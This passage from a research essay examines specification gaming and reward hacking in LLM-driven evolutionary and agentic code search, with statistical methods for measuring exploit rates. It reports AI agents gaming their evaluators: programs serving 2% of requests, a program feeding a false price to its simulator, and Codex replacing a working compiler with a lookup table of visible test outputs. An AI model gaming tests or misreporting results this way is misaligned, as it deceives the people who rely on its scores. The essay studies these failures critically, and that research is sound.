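Evolutionary experiments may not benefit as reliably, because an exploit with a believable score is less obvious than a crash. If experimenters patch only the obvious exploits, the rate of known exploits can fall towards zero while the true rate stays the same.

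## What do measurements of exploits against search budget show?

Testing these predictions requires counts of exploits at several search budgets, which few published experiments provide. The audit in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* comes close. It covered 600 logged runs, 40 for each combination of the three search methods and five tasks also tested in *Evolution or Illusion*.

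### An audit of 600 runs

Researchers at IBM checked how much of the job each run's best program had done. They had to rerun the programs for two tasks, and seven of the winning Cloudcast programs failed to rerun. PRISM is the task of scheduling work on computers that serve language models.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Serving 2% of requests | 22 of 120 (18%) |
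| Transaction scheduling | Placing as few as 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 (2.5%) |
| Cloudcast | Sending none of the data | 2 of 113 (1.8%) |
| Cloudcast | Misreporting the price | 2 of 113 (1.8%) |
| Two geometry problems | Nothing of the kind | 0 of 240 |

All the runs had the same budget, so the table can't show how the exploit rate changes with more search, but it does show how much the rate depends on the evaluator. The 95% confidence interval for the exploit rate is about 12% to 26% for PRISM and 0.5% to 7% for transaction scheduling, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The scorers for the geometry problems check the program's output themselves, and no winning program on those problems was invalid.

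Differences between search methods are much less certain. Two of the three transaction exploits came from AdaEvolve. The third presumably came from OpenEvolve, since all 40 of EvoX's winners placed every transaction. The researchers also repeated the three systems tasks with another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found no transaction exploit among 118 winners. That doesn't show that Gemini games tasks less, because if three exploits were spread at random across the 238 runs, all three would fall among the first model's runs about 13% of the time.

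The exploits varied greatly in severity. On the transaction task, they accounted for nearly all of AdaEvolve's fivefold advantage over independent sampling, but removing them cut OpenEvolve's advantage only from 1.14 to 1.02. On Cloudcast, one exploit raised EvoX's advantage from 1.05 to 1.08, too small a change to arouse suspicion. The program supplied the price data that the simulator used to calculate the cost of the program's plan. Rerunning the program gave the same false price, so the researchers caught the exploit only by comparing the program's data with the real network.

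AdaEvolve found the worst exploit early, and more search did not produce a worse one, but the paper does not report the iteration at which each exploit appeared. The researchers went through each run in order and re-ran a program only if it would have beaten the best valid one so far. This reduced the number of programs they re-ran from 200 to about six per run, but they would have missed any exploit with a lower score. They recommend storing one coverage figure for every candidate during the search, which would make re-running unnecessary and show how the number of exploits grew over the iterations.

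### Hidden tests at every step

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did follow a measure of gaming through the search. They gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run a set of visible tests, each of which covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in one query. The measure, which Zhao and colleagues call the reward hacking gap, is

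gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

An outer search strategy decided which version of the program the agent worked on next. The AIDE strategy grows a tree of versions and extends the most promising one. Linear revises a single version repeatedly and returns the last. Autoresearch also follows a single chain but keeps the version with the best visible score. All four researchers work at the company Weco AI, and three of them helped develop AIDE, so they had an interest in how it compared with the others.

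The gap, averaged over the middle half of the runs, stayed above zero at every step of the search. For two of the three agents, Codex and Claude Code, this average began fairly low and rose at later steps. The 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, stayed high throughout and often grew.

Other findings point the opposite way. With Autoresearch, the average gap stayed roughly flat. Stronger models, as ranked by the general knowledge exam MMLU, also had smaller gaps. Nearly all models passed almost all the visible tests, but the stronger ones passed more of the hidden tests. With Codex, Autoresearch produced the largest gap of the three strategies, so its flat curve does not make it the safest. With a third agent, OpenCode, AIDE produced the largest gap. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points with every strategy.

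These were tree and chain searches, without a population of candidates that compete to reproduce. A step is also much more than one evaluation, because the agent could work for ten minutes or more, revising its code as it went. Linear never chooses between versions, so when its gap grew, the agent's own revisions must have widened it, rather than selection by the outer search.

### Gaming or unfinished work?

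Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as gaming, on the grounds that the written specification already requires everything in the hidden tests. But an unfinished program that isn't gaming the tests will usually have a gap too, because a test of several features fails if any one of them is missing. Suppose each feature works with the same probability, independently of the others, and each hidden test needs three features.

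| Features that work | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 10 points |
| 30% | 30% | 3% | 27 points |
| 60% | 60% | 22% | 38 points |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 17 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The gap rises and then falls as the program improves, with no gaming at any stage. A growing gap early in a search may therefore be a sign of progress. Progress is a less plausible explanation for a gap of more than 40 points when the program already passes nearly all the visible tests.

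A gap can also arise without any search against the visible tests, as one of the case studies shows. A language model wrote Claude's C Compiler, a program of 186,000 lines, under human supervision and using a different set of tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of this 14.5-point gap came from invalid programs that it compiled but should have rejected. The median gap for AIDE's runs on the same task was much larger, at 55 points.

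Another program for the compiler task was clearly an exploit. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table of 2,900 lines, and wrote a program that looked up the answers instead of compiling. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE discarded it in favour of the table, so further search in this run raised the visible-test score by 44 percentage points but lowered the hidden-test score from 43% to zero.

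Such cases were rare. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by type of failure, far more had features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not use columns from a joined table. This fits the definition of specification gaming, since the program satisfied the tests without achieving the goal. But much of the database worked, so an exploit count should count it separately from the lookup table. Zhao and colleagues did not plot each type of failure against search steps, so their curves can't show whether more search produced more lookup tables or only more databases that partly worked.

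This distinction may also explain why stronger models did better in *SpecBench*, whereas the stronger model gamed more in Vesper's circle-packing experiments. The gap in *SpecBench* mostly measures incomplete work, which a stronger model is better able to finish. The Vesper study counted only programs that a reviewing agent judged to be exploits.

### A rise from 26% to 58%

*SpecBench* includes, as an appendix, an earlier study by the same team in which language models sped up 43 small programs for graphics processors over 100 search steps. The public score was the speed of the small program by itself, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model that used it. Zhao and colleagues counted a result as hacking if the public speed improved and the private speed did not. They report that the share of such results rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

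They describe this figure both as the share of hacking and as the difference between the public and private success rates. These two quantities are unequal if some programs become faster only in training, because such programs reduce the difference in success rates but not the share of hacking. Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with the team's overall hacking rate of 73.8% on the same tasks, since every run lasted 100 steps.

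Even if the rise is a rise in hacking, later steps may not have been more prone to it. A run can count as hacking only after it has improved the public score, so the hacking rate can rise simply because more runs have improved. Suppose two-thirds of improvements fail to carry over, however late they come. A hacking rate of 26.4% would then mean that about 40% of runs had improved by step 10, and a rate of 57.8% would mean that about 87% had improved by step 100.

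Some of the improvements that failed to carry over may also have been real. If a small program takes 1% of training time, doubling its speed cuts training time by only about 0.5%, which normal timing variation could hide.

### Longer evolution with real robots

Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016), in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, made a similar comparison with a conventional evolutionary algorithm. They evolved neural networks to control a swarm of 20 small wheeled robots, which had to gather on either of two black circles on the floor. The score was the share of robots on the more crowded circle after four minutes. Each generation had 100 networks, each tested in ten simulated trials. The best 20 passed unchanged into the next generation, and mutated copies of them made up the other 80.

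The team made 30 runs and saved the best network from each run at generations 4, 16, 64 and 256. They tested every saved network once in simulation and once on the real robots. Between generations 64 and 256, as the budget grew from 6,400 to 25,600 evaluations, the average score in simulation rose while the average score in reality fell. Both changes were statistically significant at the 95% level. Birattari and colleagues call the effect overdesign, by analogy with overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data more closely but does worse on new data.

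Severity therefore increased with the search budget in this experiment, and the extra search made the real swarm perform worse. The experiment tested the same runs at successive stages, so differences between runs can't explain the change. But it covered only one task and one algorithm, with the same population size throughout, and Birattari and colleagues call the results preliminary. It also measured a loss of performance without identifying an exploit in each network. Such data are scarce partly because they take so long to collect. The 120 tests on real robots took eight hours of running time alone and produced four points on a curve.

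In a later study from the same laboratory, *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) compared several evolutionary methods under a fixed search budget. They tested the methods on five swarm tasks, with ten runs of each method per task. All of the methods did well in simulation but much worse on real robots, where they barely beat a program that moved at random. The more advanced methods were no better than the simple one that Birattari's team had used, either in simulation or on real robots.

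The random program scored about the same in simulation and on real robots, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate for robots that no search had adapted to it. The evolved controllers had probably come to depend on the simulator's remaining errors. For instance, simulated robots slid along each other and the walls, while real ones tended to get stuck. A method called Chocolate, which could only combine behaviours that people had written in advance, lost much less performance on real robots.

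### What one exploit in three runs can show

Most of the other experiments had too few runs to estimate an exploit rate at even one budget. The blinking bug in Q\*bert appeared in one run out of three, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 91% for the true rate. At a true rate of 0.8%, three runs would produce at least one exploit only 2.5% of the time, and at 91% they would produce one or none only 2.5% of the time.

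More runs narrow the interval, but slowly.

| Exploits found | 95% interval for the exploit rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 runs | 0.8% to 91% |
| 10 in 30 runs | 17% to 53% |
| 100 in 300 runs | 28% to 39% |

Finding no exploits in a small sample is equally weak evidence. If three runs contain none, the true rate could still be as high as 71%.

Comparing two budgets takes even more runs. If a tenfold increase in search doubled the exploit rate from 10% to 20%, an experimenter would need about 200 runs at each budget for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate instead doubled from 2.5%, the rate in the transaction task, to 5%, the experimenter would need about 900 runs at each budget. With 40 runs per method, as in the IBM experiments, such a doubling would probably go undetected.

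### Planting bugs of known rarity

A better experiment would plant bugs whose rarity the experimenter knows. In ordinary software, nobody knows how many exploits exist, so a search that finds none may have missed them, or there may have been none to find. The program can also record every candidate that triggers a planted bug, so no one has to judge afterwards what counts as an exploit.

For example, each candidate could be a string of 100 bits encoding a solution to a task. A planted bug adds a false bonus to the score whenever certain bits match a secret pattern. A random string matches a seven-bit pattern about once in 128 tries, a 14-bit pattern once in 16,384, and a 20-bit pattern about once in a million. With several bugs of each length, the experimenter can test the theoretical prediction that finding each rarer group takes a fixed multiple of the search needed for the previous group.

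Selection can build a pattern up gradually if each matching bit adds to the score, so a pattern's rarity among random candidates is not enough to predict whether evolution will find it. Half the bugs should therefore reward partial matches and half only complete ones. Some bonuses should exceed the best legitimate score and others should fall below it, because a legitimate solution can displace only an exploit that scores lower. The experimenter also needs to run the same task without bugs to see how well the search does without exploits.

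*Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) describes a testing program, RELINE, that learned to play games containing planted bugs. In a game with four planted bugs, it found all four in 879 of 1,000 episodes on average, compared with 25 for an ordinary game-playing program. But RELINE was rewarded for finding bugs, so its success shows only that planted bugs are easy to count.

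*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) comes closer, because its search received only the score. Ray wrote deliberately faulty versions of the checking programs that reward language models during training. One of them, for arithmetic, accepted an answer if the first number in it was correct, whatever the model finally concluded. In 100 trials for each type of checker, Ray drew answers from a fixed pool and recorded how many attempts it took to get a wrong one accepted. With the faulty arithmetic checker, two attempts were enough in 94 trials and four were enough in all 100. Strict versions of the checkers accepted no wrong answers.

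These counts fit the discovery formula for independent sampling. A success rate of 94% after two attempts implies about 76% per attempt, which predicts 99.6% after four. However, bugs this common are little help in studying long searches, because the success rate is already close to 100% by the fourth attempt. Ray also ran a small evolutionary search that kept and mutated the highest-scoring answers. By the last round, the faulty arithmetic checker was rewarding 97% of the answers, and the strict checker accepted only 15% of those. He did not vary the population size or the number of generations.

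### Varying the search

Population size and number of generations need to vary separately, because the same number of evaluations can give different results in a few large generations than in many small ones. One plan would use populations of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, each with a total of 100 million evaluations, so the smallest would run for a million generations and the largest for 1,000. Plots of exploit rate against evaluations will coincide for all four populations if the rate depends only on the number of evaluations, and will differ if it also depends on how those evaluations are divided into generations.

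An experimenter can use one long run to measure smaller budgets too, because a run of a million generations also shows what had happened after 1,000 and 10,000. This works only if the algorithm doesn't depend on the planned length of the run, as it would if mutations became smaller toward the end.

With 200 runs for each population size, the plan takes 80 billion evaluations. At 10,000 evaluations per second on each processor, which is realistic only for a very simple task, 100 processors would finish in about 22 hours. A search that uses a language model needs far more computation. In the IBM experiments, 40 runs of one method on one task used 194 million tokens on average, so 200 runs of only 200 iterations each would use almost a billion. Such a study should also record tokens, because *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* found that each new program took between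 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the method and the task.

### Recording the time to the first exploit

For each run, the experimenter should record when the first exploit appears, not just whether one does. Some runs will end without one. Statisticians call these runs censored, because we know only that the first exploit would have come after the run stopped.

Suppose ten runs last up to 1,000 generations each. Four find an exploit, at generations 50, 120, 300 and 700, and the other six find none. Averaging the four successes gives a mean time to an exploit of 293 generations, which is far too low because it leaves out the slow runs. Counting each of the other six as 1,000 gives 717, which is still too low because those runs had not found an exploit by then. If the chance of a discovery is the same in every generation, the right estimate is the total number of generations searched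 divided by the number of discoveries, which is 7,170 / 4, or about 1,790.

The chance of finding an exploit may well change during a run, and the recorded times show how. It will rise if the population first has to acquire some skill, and fall if many runs get stuck where they can't reach an exploit. Standard methods for censored data, which medical researchers use to study survival, can estimate the curve without assuming a constant chance.

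Those methods assume that the reason a run stopped is unrelated to how close it was to an exploit. This is true of a power cut but may not be true of a crash, because an exploit can itself crash the simulator. The experimenter should check for that before treating a crashed run as censored.

Studies should also record the first appearance of an exploit separately from the final winner, because an exploit may appear early and later lose to a better legitimate solution. Counting only winners, as in the audit of 600 runs, would miss that exploit, while counting first appearances would overstate how often the search ends with one.

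### Scoring winners on an independent measure

Measuring severity requires a second score that the search has not used. Rerunning the same evaluator is not enough, as the false Cloudcast price showed. For planted bugs, the experimenter can recalculate the score without the bonuses. For natural bugs in a robot simulator, the second score can come from another simulator built on different assumptions, which *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* calls a pseudo-reality. A controller that relies on an error in the first simulator will probably do worse in the second unless both contain the same error.

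Researchers should also apply the second measure to some candidates that no search selected, as Hasselmann and colleagues did with their random program. If unselected candidates lose 10% of their score on the second measure and winners lose 40%, then 10 percentage points of the winners' loss reflect a general difference between the two measures, and only the other 30 are evidence of exploitation.

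The experimenter should look at the second score only after the search ends. If that score influences when to stop or which run to report, it becomes part of the selection, and the winners may exploit its errors too.
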